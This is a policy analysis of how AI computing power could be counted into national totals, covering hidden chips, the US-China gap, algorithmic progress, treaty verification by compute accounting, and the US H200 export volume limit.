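Tracking new chips doesn't help inspectors find chips sold before the tracking begins. Owners would declare most of these older chips, but inspectors would have to search for the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this search the part of verification most likely to fail. They cannot rule out that a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e would escape detection if its owner tried to hide it, although a site at the upper end of that range would be hard to conceal.

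They also suggest an upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Much of the 4.5 million H100e without a named owner could probably be traced with more work, leaving on the order of a million. That rough guess may be too low, since Epoch AI's upper estimate for smuggling alone is 1.6 million. But a single owner is very unlikely to hold all the missing chips.

If the guess is right, a world count would miss about 1 million of the 20.2 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, or about 5 percent. That share would fall to about 2 percent after one year and 0.7 percent after two if every new chip were tracked and the stock kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year. Under a treaty that stopped growth, the share would stay near 5 percent until the chips wore out.

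If 5 percent of all chips continue to go missing and the total keeps growing at the same rate, delaying the count by a year would raise the number of H100e unaccounted for at the start from 1 million to 2.6 million.

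## What does a national total say about what a country can do?

Even if inspectors found every AI chip, including the smuggled ones, and governments agreed on a unit and on whose chips were whose, a state's rivals would have an exact total but would still have to work out what the state could do with those chips. Two million H100e could train one very large model, run more than 100,000 copies of a smaller one, or recommend videos on a billion phones.

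### One laboratory or the whole country

In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Barath Harithas argues that national totals are the wrong measure. Harithas projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. The American lead in computing power would be even larger than this three-to-one lead in chips, because American chips are faster. But in Harithas's view China doesn't have to match the American total. It needs enough chips in one laboratory to train a model as good as the best American one, and it could already build a cluster of 100,000 chips, as large as the leading American training clusters of the time.

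Whether such a cluster would keep up depends on its chips. Matching 100,000 H100s in training takes about 669,000 H20s, nearly half of all the H20s China bought. The roughly 116,000 H800s would have been enough only if one laboratory had got nearly all of them.

The largest clusters have also grown since then. Colossus 2 now has about 1.1 million H100e, about 60 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China, although China has added chips since. Harithas expected something like this, and argued that if one model takes millions of chips by 2030, a mixture of smuggled, slowed-down and domestic chips won't be enough. The national total limits how many chips one laboratory can gather, and that limit matters more as training runs grow.

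American laboratories still use much less computing power than their country has. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five developers of frontier models (the most capable at a given time) with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. The table shows newer central estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), as shares of the 16 million H100e that were probably running.

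| Laboratory | H100e, December 2025 | Share of the world's running compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 4% |
| All five | 6,127,000 | 38% |

The other chips ran recommender systems, smaller developers' models, and models for images, biology and robots, among other things.

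These figures support Harithas. If China had given one laboratory all 1.8 million H100e inside its borders, that laboratory would have had slightly more computing power than OpenAI, even though the American total was about eight times China's. But the rest of China would then have had no AI chips, and Chinese chips are in fact scattered too. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, calculated that Huawei's Ascend chips could in theory perform 10^28 operations a year, enough for about 20 training runs the size of xAI's Grok 4. They still doubted that the chips could produce a leading model, because dozens of developers shared them, much of the capacity went to inference, and large Ascend clusters had run far below their rated speed.

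The gap between laboratories is smaller than the gap between national totals because both countries divide up their chips. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one between the countries, but about 3.5 to one between a leading American laboratory and its Chinese counterpart.

That difference may shrink, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been buying compute faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI calculates that if the two started with 20 percent of the world's compute and their share of it grew by 33 percent each year, they would have about 80 percent within five years. A national total would then be a much better guide to what a country's best laboratory can do than it is now.

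### The same chips with better methods

Training a model of a given quality takes less compute every year, because developers find better training methods and better data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. They usually measure it by picking a level of performance and calculating how fast the compute that models needed to reach it fell.

Estimates of algorithmic progress in *The Closing Window* (2026) range from 3× to 60× per year. The highest comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which weights some levels of performance more heavily than others. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026) gives a best guess of 10× per year, with an 80 percent range of 2× to 50×.

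The range is wide because developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and because tests become too easy before they can show a long trend. Comparing only two models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that difference would imply a roughly 240-million-fold improvement in efficiency.

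Even the low estimates are high enough to separate two countries with the same total. Suppose states A and B each have 1,000,000 H100e, and each trains a model on 100,000 of them for 90 days at 40 percent of rated speed. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so each run performs

100,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^26 operations.

Now suppose B's methods are a year behind A's. If methods improve threefold a year, B's model is only as good as one that A could train with a third of the compute, and B would need 300,000 chips to catch up. If methods improve tenfold a year, B would need all 1,000,000.

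A country can also do more with the same total a year later. Suppose a treaty freezes A's stock at 1,000,000 H100e. The run that took 90 days would take 30 after a year of threefold progress, or 9 after a year of tenfold progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar example at the slower rate, in which a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024.

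Running a model at a given quality also takes less computing power over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) looked at the prices companies charge to run open-weight models. Anyone with the hardware can offer these models, so competition should keep prices close to costs. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the 2025 paper found that efficiency improved about threefold a year after adjusting for falling hardware prices. At that rate, A's frozen stock could answer three times as many questions after a year, at the same quality.

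Progress in methods doesn't always make compute less important, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in one of 3 × 10^16. Two improvements whose benefits grow with scale in this way accounted for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023. If that is typical, a state with more compute gains more from the same published method. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the result for large models is extrapolated to training runs 100,000 times as large.

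### Longer reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. A model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer, even though its weights stay the same. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities then rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved scores on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as ten times the training compute would.

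Developers have therefore had less reason to put all their compute into one enormous training run. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI used a smaller model and concentrated on the later stages of its training.

A state with a small total of computing power can benefit from longer reasoning if it has only a few hard problems to solve, since it can let a model work on each for hours. But if each answer takes ten times as many tokens, the same chips produce roughly a tenth as many answers. Longer reasoning therefore makes the total a worse guide to the hardest problem a state can solve, but the total still limits how many problems the state can work on at once.

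### Training on several sites

Chips in different cities can also train one model, but they normally have to combine their changes to the weights very often. Sending Kimi K2's file over a 10-gigabit link takes 13 minutes, which would be far too long to wait after every change. Developers can build much faster links between sites, or let each site work alone for a while before combining the results.

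Harithas mentions reports that China already trains models across several data centres. In November 2025 Microsoft described a dedicated fibre network that would let its sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta work on the same training job. Training is easier to spread across sites for reasoning models, because much of it consists of attempting problems, and each attempt can run separately. Prime Intellect, a US start-up, trained its 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025, using computers around the world.

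As it becomes easier to train one model across several sites, the largest model a country could train depends less on the size of its largest site and more on its national total. But a company can also combine sites in several countries, and then no single territorial total includes all the chips it used.

### Small models on drones

Gupta and Reddie's more basic objection, in *The LLM Mirage* (2026), is that American policy rests on a false belief that the danger from AI grows in proportion to the compute used to train the largest language models. They argue that officials adopted this belief partly because chips are easy to count. A tank's military value lies largely in the machine itself, whereas an AI system's depends more on how an army uses it.

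Their best example is Ukraine, whose forces run models with only millions of parameters on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer with about a fourteenth of the power of an H200. If that ratio holds for rated speed, 100,000 of these computers would add up to about 7,100 H100e, or 0.4 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate of the total inside China. A treaty with a minimum chip speed would probably not cover them. Another example is a Chinese dataset for training a model to find the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A country could build such a model with very few chips, and its national total would not reveal it.

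Gupta and Reddie also point out that Chinese companies trained leading models, such as DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with American export rules. This is weaker evidence, because complying with the rules did not mean using slow chips. DeepSeek used H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s.

Some critics of compute thresholds propose replacing them with tests of what AI systems can do, updated as the systems change. Such tests would catch a small targeting model that a chip count misses, if the testers could get access to it. A rival state is unlikely to hand over its military models, but outsiders can estimate how many chips it has without its help. The critics are right about weapons that need little compute, but their argument doesn't show that compute is unimportant for work that needs a lot.

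### Compute as a strategic resource

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, argues the opposite in *Compute is a Strategic Resource*. It compares compute to oil and steel in the twentieth century, because compute is also scarce, controllable, concentrated in a few countries and useful to both an economy and an army. A country without enough oil could not fight a long mechanised war, even though nobody could have predicted the outcome of a particular battle from a country's oil supply.

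IAPS argues that compute remains important even as training methods improve. DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4's performance at roughly a tenth of the training cost, but when training becomes cheaper, developers also train larger models and serve more customers, so they still want more chips. IAPS also rejects the idea that scarcity gives Chinese companies an advantage by forcing them to be efficient. If having less compute helped, governments would tax imports of AI chips and companies would sell theirs, but instead they compete to buy more.

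This argument shows that compute is valuable, but not that a national total predicts what a country can do. Such a prediction is most convincing for how much work the country can get done.

Chips limit how many copies of a model can run at once. Parrack therefore argues that if American and Chinese models were equally good, a nine-to-one advantage in compute would let the United States run about nine times as many AI agents in its economy and armed forces. The gap could be even larger if both countries used the same amount of compute for research. If China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, and each uses half a unit for research, China has 0.5 left to run agents and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much.

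The estimate's accuracy depends on the ratio it starts from. In recent comparisons, the American advantage is five to one (AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*), seven to one (Hoover Institution's *America and China*) or nine to one (Parrack). Any of these ratios would give the United States several times as many agents. Its lead is probably larger when measured in a unit designed for agents, because American companies can buy the newest chips.

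Developers need compute for experiments as well as for training finished models. About half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training in 2025. Epoch AI says that in 2024, most of OpenAI's research and training compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Ho (2026) notes in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

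Research speeds up by less than the increase in compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times as much compute might do research 1.9 times as fast. That is close to the square root of 3.5, and by the same rule, a laboratory with nine times as much compute would do research about three times as fast.

Some kinds of research may need very little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would have been possible with only eight H100s. But the compute needed for the more demanding improvements doubled every year, and some ideas that work in a small test fail in a large model. A state with few chips can invent useful methods, but it may be slow to find out which ones work at full scale.

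**Widespread use.** Lennart Heim predicted in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that Chinese models would probably equal American ones in 2025. He still expected America's larger stock of chips to matter a great deal, because it would let more of the economy use AI. A version of the essay published as RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) adds that export controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than any one training run. This seems right, because a government can give one important project all the chips it needs by taking them from others, but it can't do that for every company and ministry at once.

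Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

### Seven months behind

The gap between American and Chinese models is a rough test of what totals predict. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models have reached each level of capability an average of seven months after American ones, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In November 2026 Dan Wang, writing for the Hoover Institution, put the lag at six to nine months.

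Other measures make the gap look smaller. Stanford University's AI Index found a difference of only 2.7 percent between the best US and Chinese models (Caixin Global, *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance*, 2026). In July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 came third in an independent ranking, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026).

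A simple calculation shows how long a lag to expect from a difference in compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If methods also improve three to ten times a year, the two together are equivalent to 15 to 50 times more compute each year. A country with less compute, but the same methods, then reaches the leader's present level after

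lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth).

| Leader's advantage in compute | Lag if growth is 15 times a year | Lag if growth is 50 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 (leading laboratories) | 5.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 7 to 1 (countries) | 8.6 months | 6.0 months |
| 9 to 1 (countries) | 9.7 months | 6.7 months |

The observed lag of seven months is within the range for the countries and a little longer than the range for the laboratories. So a large difference in compute is consistent with a short lag, because the whole field moves fast. Once the follower had caught up, it would still have only a seventh or a ninth as much compute as the leader for running its models.

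The match is not strong evidence that compute causes the lag. The calculation assumes that Chinese developers work out the same methods at the same time, but they also learn from American models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate capabilities China develops with its own compute, talent and data from those it gets through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage. Without that help, the lag might be longer. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that some analysts give more of the credit to efficient methods.

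### Questions for a total

An exact total would answer some questions about a country much better than others.

| Question | What the total shows | What else an analyst needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| How large a model could it train? | An upper limit | How many chips one developer can gather |
| How many agents could it run? | A rough number | Chip types, the model, electricity and software |
| How fast could its laboratories do research? | A rough comparison | How they divide the chips, and how good their researchers are |
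| How good is its best model? | Very little | Results of tests on the model |
| Can it build a targeting system for drones? | Nothing | Its data, engineers and drones |

Even where a national total is informative, it is more useful when the difference between two countries is large. By the estimates above, a year's lead in methods is equivalent to having three to ten times as much training compute, so a state with twice its rival's chips could still train the weaker model, but this would be very unlikely if it had fifty times as many.

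## Which AI quantities can be summed into a national total?

Some critics think nobody should try to total AI at all. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that AI is a general-purpose capability and that states compete over its inputs, such as computing power, chip factories, talent and energy.

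Dodge and Hochberg give the example of a model that writes a legal brief in the morning, drafts a phishing campaign at noon and helps design a protein in the evening. An inspector who took an inventory before and after would find no change. In their view, countries compete in GPU-hours (hours of work by AI chips), model weights, and the engineers and electricity needed to use both. They write, "None of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings." According to a closing note, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote this part of the article, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.

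The objection combines claims about what a count would mean, whether anyone could check it, and whether rival states would keep an agreement. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

### Is it a category error to count AI?

Governments count many general-purpose goods. Countries report their oil stocks in barrels, for example, even though oil fuels ambulances as well as tanks. A total of AI chips likewise makes sense as a measure of capacity, though Dodge and Hochberg are right that it would be misleading as a count of weapons. They argue that China is behind in the hardware for running advanced models, and that the United States should keep it behind by denying it chips. Nobody can tell whether that policy is working without adding up China's chips.

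*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another US think tank, uses a sum of this kind to defend export controls. It assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, the combined computing power of Huawei's chips would equal about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei would fall further behind in computing power while making five times as many chips, because Nvidia's total is growing faster.

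The claim about inspections is right for model weights, which anyone can copy, but not for everything else on the list. Governments have capped numbers of people before, as when the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men. A cap on AI engineers would still work badly, because one engineer may be worth fifty others and any of them can resign or emigrate. Electricity is easy to inspect because power stations are large and their output is metered. GPU-hours are hard to verify with present methods, but the chips that produce them are physical objects that an inspector can count.

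Dodge and Hochberg also cite smuggled chips, and Chinese organisations that seek access to restricted chips through the cloud. Those leaks are serious for a government that wants to keep every chip out of China. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips make up a third of what Chinese companies own but about 3 percent of the world's total, so leaving them out would distort a total for China much more than a world total.

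Dodge and Hochberg expect that China would sign an agreement and then cheat, while American courts would hold American companies to it. They may well be right about the politics. But in their account of the Versailles Treaty, the weakness was enforcement rather than monitoring, since the other parties knew that Germany was violating the treaty and lacked the will to act. Scher and colleagues, who drafted a treaty to limit AI training, also concede that the political will for one does not yet exist.

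National totals don't require a treaty. China already publishes one, researchers estimate others without asking permission, and a US licensing rule contains a national sum.

### Eleven candidates

A tank is a separate, clearly military object that has one holder at a time and is hard to hide. Tanks are also similar enough to add together, and their number changes slowly. The table compares eleven AI quantities with tanks on all of these properties except being clearly military, which is true only of dedicated military machines.

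| Quantity | Does it add up without double counting? | Basis | Where it falls short of a tank | Good for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models and copies | No | None that works for open weights | Nearly everywhere | A checklist of capabilities |
| Training runs above a threshold | Yes, if each joint run goes to one state | Developer's country | Runs differ greatly in size and can be secret | Deciding what to inspect |
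| Training compute | Yes, if states share out joint models | Developer's country | Secret runs are missing | Comparing past efforts |
| Chips by type | Yes | Territory, ownership or use | Changes fast | The main declaration |
| H100e | Yes | Same as for chips | Chips are alike only for some work | Comparing training capacity |
| Chips produced or imported | Yes, after subtracting exports | Territory | Changes fast | Updating and checking a total |
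| Data centre power | Yes, if all figures are for equipment | Territory | A megawatt can run very different chips | A rough check from outside |
| Electricity used | Yes | Territory | Includes work other than AI | Showing how hard sites are working |
| Chip-hours | Yes, if nobody declares the same work twice | Use | Outsiders cannot see it | Proving that a state kept to a limit |
| Dedicated military machines | Yes | Ownership or sole use | Leaves out shared clouds | A minimum for military capacity |
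| Spending | Only at one stage of the supply chain | Buyer's country | Prices differ and change | An early sign of growth |

Chips are the most like tanks. Each one is in one building and usually has one owner, so chips of each type can be summed as long as every state counts them on the same basis. Converting the list to H100 equivalents (H100e) gives a single number but hides whether the chips suit training or inference. Dedicated military machines can also be summed, but a ministry can lower the total by moving work to an ordinary cloud. Models are the least like tanks, because a state that gives one away still has as many as before.

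### Training runs and training compute

A training run is an event, so a state can declare how many it carried out in a year. The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs of more than 10^24 operations. They chose this threshold partly because some recent models are only slightly above it, citing about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

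Counting training runs above a compute threshold treats very unequal runs as equal. Training xAI's Grok 4 took roughly 100 times as much computation as training gpt-oss-120B, but each would count as one run. If state A had one run of 10^26 operations and state B had twenty runs of 2 × 10^24 operations each, B would have twenty times as many runs but less than half as much training compute.

A developer could also stop a run just below the threshold and let a partner continue it under another name. To prevent this, the threshold would have to apply to all the computation that went into the weights, not only the latest stage. A count of large runs is a reasonable way to decide where inspectors should look, but a poor measure of how much training a country does.

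Adding up the operations used to train models accounts for differences in their size. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* sums the estimated training compute of models in Epoch AI's database of notable models, by country and year of publication. The United States and China account for nearly all of the total.

When organisations in several countries develop a model together, Poleg divides its compute equally between those countries. If a model took 9 × 10^25 operations and its developers are in the United States, France and Canada, each country gets 3 × 10^25, so the national figures still add up to the model's total. Counting the whole model for each country would give a sum of 27 × 10^25.

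Poleg also removes repeated country names, so a model from two American companies and a French university counts half for each country, even if the university contributed two researchers and no chips. The equal split prevents double counting, but it doesn't show where the computation took place or who paid for it. Dividing credit by where the chips are located would be more informative if developers published those locations.

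A national total of training compute includes only models for which an estimate exists, so it understates the compute of a country that trains models in secret. Poleg describes the result as the make-up of one dataset and not a census. The total also leaves out compute used for experiments, which made up most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024.

Fine-tuning creates another risk of double counting. If a French company uses 10^23 operations to adapt an American model that took 10^25 to train, only the 10^23 should be added to France's total. A database that recorded 1.01 × 10^25 for the French model would count the American training twice.

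Unlike a stock of chips, a past year's total for training compute changes only if it is corrected. But adding several years together is questionable because an operation performed in 2026 achieves much more than one performed in 2022. Training compute is therefore most useful for comparing what countries did in the same year.

### Chips made and imported

A count of new chips is a flow, and it keeps a yearly inventory current. For a territorial total, the addition in any period is

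chips produced + chips imported − chips exported.

It is easy to forget to subtract exports when adding up countries' chip imports. If 1,000 chips go from Taiwan to Malaysia for assembly into servers and then to China, Malaysia and China each record 1,000 imports, for a total of 2,000. Subtracting Malaysia's 1,000 exports gives the correct total of 1,000.

Production totals can also count the same chip twice, because several countries can take part in making it. According to *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (Center for a New American Security, 2026), Huawei probably used a front company to obtain nearly three million chips that TSMC had made for Huawei's Ascend 910B. If Taiwan counted the chips when they left the factory and China counted the finished Ascends, both would count the same silicon. Every state therefore has to count at the same stage, preferably packaging.

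### Power and electricity

Data centre power is one of the easiest quantities to estimate from outside, and megawatts can be summed across buildings. To convert them into computing power, an analyst has to know which chips the buildings contain. The figures below come from Epoch AI or are calculated from its estimates of how much power each chip and its supporting equipment draw.

| Hardware | H100e per megawatt of computing equipment |
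|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 688 |
| Amazon's Trainium2 | 754 |
| Nvidia mix, based on OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 | 945 |
| Google's recent TPUs | 1,009 |
| GB200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation | 1,211 |

One hundred megawatts can support from 69,000 to 121,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), depending on the chips. Large fleets usually mix chips, which narrows the range. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and Epoch AI did not know the proportions. Raising the assumed share of Amazon's Trainium2 from 20 to 80 percent lowered Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic from 1.3 million to only 1.11 million H100e.

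Confusing equipment power with site power can cause a bigger error. Equipment power is what the servers and network draw at their peak. Site power also includes cooling and electrical losses, and Epoch AI puts it at 1.1 to 1.7 times equipment power. OpenAI did not specify which it meant when it reported 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent chance that it meant equipment power, partly because site power would imply a surprisingly low total of just over 1 million H100e, compared with Epoch AI's central estimate of 1.74 million.

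Suppose a state declares 1,000 megawatts and nothing more. If this is equipment power, the total is between 688,000 H100e (all H100s) and 1,211,000 (all GB200s). If it is site power, and the ratio of site power to equipment power is 1.7, only 588 megawatts reach the equipment and the total could be as low as 405,000. Specifying that the figure is equipment power would rule out totals below 688,000, and stating the mix of chips would remove most of the remaining doubt.

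Companies are often vague about what their computing figures measure. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, but Epoch AI could not tell whether that meant half of the power, the money or the calculations.

A national total of power figures can also include the same capacity twice. A site with a 100-megawatt grid connection and 100 megawatts of backup generators has 100 megawatts of load, not 200. When one company builds a data centre and another rents it, both may announce its full capacity.

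A treaty limit in megawatts would restrain the construction of new sites, but owners could still add computing power at existing sites by upgrading their chips. Replacing H100s with GB200s, for example, could raise a building's rated computing power by 76 percent without increasing its electricity use.

Electricity used is power multiplied by time, and a meter records it. Equipment that draws 1,000 megawatts at its peak could use 8.76 terawatt-hours in a year. If the meter shows 5.26, the average draw was 60 percent of the maximum. That doesn't mean the chips were busy 60 percent of the time, because idle chips use electricity too. If an idle chip drew 20 percent of its full power, then

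0.6 = 0.2 + 0.8 × busy share,

and the chips were busy half of the time. The meter also can't separate training from inference, or AI from ordinary web hosting in the same building. Its readings are more useful for testing a declaration than for replacing one. A data centre that claims to have been idle all month should have a small electricity bill.

### Chip-hours and compute accounting

Chip-hours measure how much a stock of chips was used. Dodge and Hochberg call them GPU-hours, and their strongest doubts about inspection concern this quantity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a way to check chip-hours called compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. Inspectors verify as many entries as they can, and the operator then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

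Suppose a data centre has 20,000 H100s, and a treaty forbids training runs of more than 10^24 operations. In 90 days the chips can supply

20,000 × 24 × 90 = 43.2 million chip-hours.

At 40 percent of its rated speed, one H100 performs about 7.9 × 10^14 operations per second, so a forbidden run would take about 351,000 chip-hours. To rule one out, the inspectors must account for all but 351,000 of the 43.2 million chip-hours, or 99.2 percent. If the limit were 10^26 operations, a forbidden run would take 35 million chip-hours, and accounting for about a fifth of the total would be enough. Compute accounting therefore becomes much harder as the limit falls.

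The register also has to cover idle time. If the chips were busy 60 percent of the time, that leaves about 17 million chip-hours, enough for 49 forbidden runs. The operator would have to prove that the chips were idle during those hours, and electricity readings could help.

A forbidden run can also be spread over many sites. Suppose 100 data centres each leave 3,600 chip-hours unexplained. No inspector would worry about one such site, because two chips could supply more than that over the 90 days. Together, the sites have 360,000 unexplained chip-hours, which is enough for a forbidden run. The relevant national total is the sum of unexplained hours at every site, and nobody can calculate it without first finding all the chips.

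*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests several ways to check the entries. Inspectors could repeat some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. They could try to identify the type of work from measurements such as power use, though a state could probably disguise it. They could also restrict the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links inside it but an outside link that can carry text and is too slow for the constant exchanges of a large training run.

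Inspectors who repeat a declared calculation and get the declared answer still cannot tell how many times the operator performed it. An operator could perform a calculation once, save the result and declare that it had performed the calculation ten times. If the calculation took 100,000 chip-hours, the register would show a million, and the operator could use the other 900,000 for something undeclared.

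Inspectors could refuse to count identical entries more than once, but honest data centres also repeat a lot of work. In the test by WEKA and Nebius, reusing saved results let each chip produce 3.7 times as many tokens. An operator who did this secretly could declare 3.7 million chip-hours for work that took 1 million, and the questions and answers in the register would all be real. To catch this, inspectors would need evidence of when each calculation took place, such as the traffic between chips, or they could add fresh random numbers to the work so that saved results were useless.

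Most of these methods still need years of research, and setting up a data centre that two rival governments trust may be harder than developing the software, so Dodge and Hochberg are right that nobody can reliably verify a rival's chip-hours today. But more physical access can replace some of the missing technology, and their stronger claim that chip-hours cannot be inspected at all goes beyond the evidence. Even with good methods, compute accounting would be better suited to checking a limit on large training runs than to producing a yearly national total, because it can show that no run exceeded the limit without describing all the computing that took place.

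### Spending

Spending on chips, buildings and salaries can be added up in money, but the total may count the same chips more than once because they generate several payments. SpaceX bought chips from Nvidia for its Colossus sites and, according to Epoch AI, agreed to rent 110,000 of them to Google from October 2026. If Google rents them on to its own customers, adding the purchase, Google's rent and the customers' bills would count the same capacity three times, so a sound total would include only one of these payments.

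Prices also differ too much for dollars to measure computing power. Google's contract costs $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100e, or about $4.50 per H100e per hour. Epoch AI assumed that Meta paid about $1.34 in 2025. For $1 billion, a buyer could rent about 85,000 H100e for a year at the price assumed for Meta, but only about 25,000 at Google's. Google's own TPUs probably cost it less than a dollar per H100e per hour, because it doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin on them.

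Two companies' spending can be a misleading measure of their relative computing capacity, even within one country. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42 percent as much as OpenAI. But OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of that year, about three quarters of OpenAI's own. Anthropic may have paid less for its chips or added most of them late in the year. OpenAI may also have misjudged Anthropic's capacity.

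Announced spending is even less reliable. Dodge and Hochberg note that Stargate, a $500 billion project that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, had spent far less than planned by mid-2026. Spending figures can show a coming build-up before the chips arrive, but they shouldn't replace a count of the chips.

### Half of American sales

In January 2026 the US government put a national sum into its export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider, case by case, licence applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar or slower chips to China. Officials had previously expected to refuse these applications. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes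 per second.

One condition of the US rule on AI chip exports to China and Macau limits volume by total processing performance (TPP). The combined TPP of a product exported there may be no more than 50 percent of the combined TPP of that product shipped to US customers, counted from its first commercial shipment in the United States. The rule's introduction describes the limit as half of the amount of the product that US customers have received for use in the United States, and McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* describes it as a number of chips.

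For a single product, the two descriptions give the same answer. If Nvidia has shipped 1.7 million H200s to US customers, then

1,700,000 × 15,832 × 0.5 ÷ 15,832 = 850,000 chips.

The TPP cancels out, so an official can still check the limit by counting chips. TPP would matter only if an exporter could pool several products in one application. Nvidia could then use American sales of H100s to justify exporting more H200s, which have the same TPP but faster memory. The words "the same advanced computing commodities" probably rule this out, but the text would be clearer if it applied the limit to each product separately.

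Outsiders can only estimate the limit, because Nvidia doesn't publish H200 sales by country. CNAS started from about 2 million H200s sold in total and assumed that 85 percent went to the United States, which gives the limit of 850,000 above. It based the 85 percent on estimates of where the world's AI supercomputers are, not on H200 sales. Including AMD's MI325X, a comparable chip, raises the limit to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. McGuire took the 2 million to be American sales and got a limit of about 1 million H200s. IFP also estimated up to a million chips.

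The sum counts deliveries since a product went on sale, as IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* also explains, so it doesn't fall when chips break or their owners retire them. Both sides of the limit count chips by location, so an H200 in Shanghai counts as exported to China even if a Russian company rents it, although the exporter has to give the government a list of such remote users. The sum excludes Chinese-made and smuggled chips, so the limit doesn't cap China's total.

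The formula does remove the incentive to design special chips for China, as Nvidia did with the H20. A chip made only for China would have no American sales, so its export limit, which is half of those sales, would be zero.

Extending the same formula to newer chips would allow far more computing power. McGuire calculates that half of American sales of the GB300 could be 2.5 million chips. At 2.5 H100e each, that is about 6.3 million H100e, more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power China owned or rented.

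The volume limit is also easier to check than the rule's other conditions. The exporter must report how many units it has shipped in the United States, and an independent American laboratory tests a sample of the chips to confirm their speed and memory. The exporter must also certify that its sales to China won't delay any American order or take factory capacity from American customers, but IFP points out that the rule gives no method for judging this. McGuire thinks officials could rarely prove that an exporter had knowingly made a false statement. However, CNAS notes that the administration can change the rule or approve exports above the volume limit.

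In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released data on the licences. According to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000. The approved total is very close to the limit CNAS had estimated, though the committee counted chips and CNAS counted H200 equivalents.

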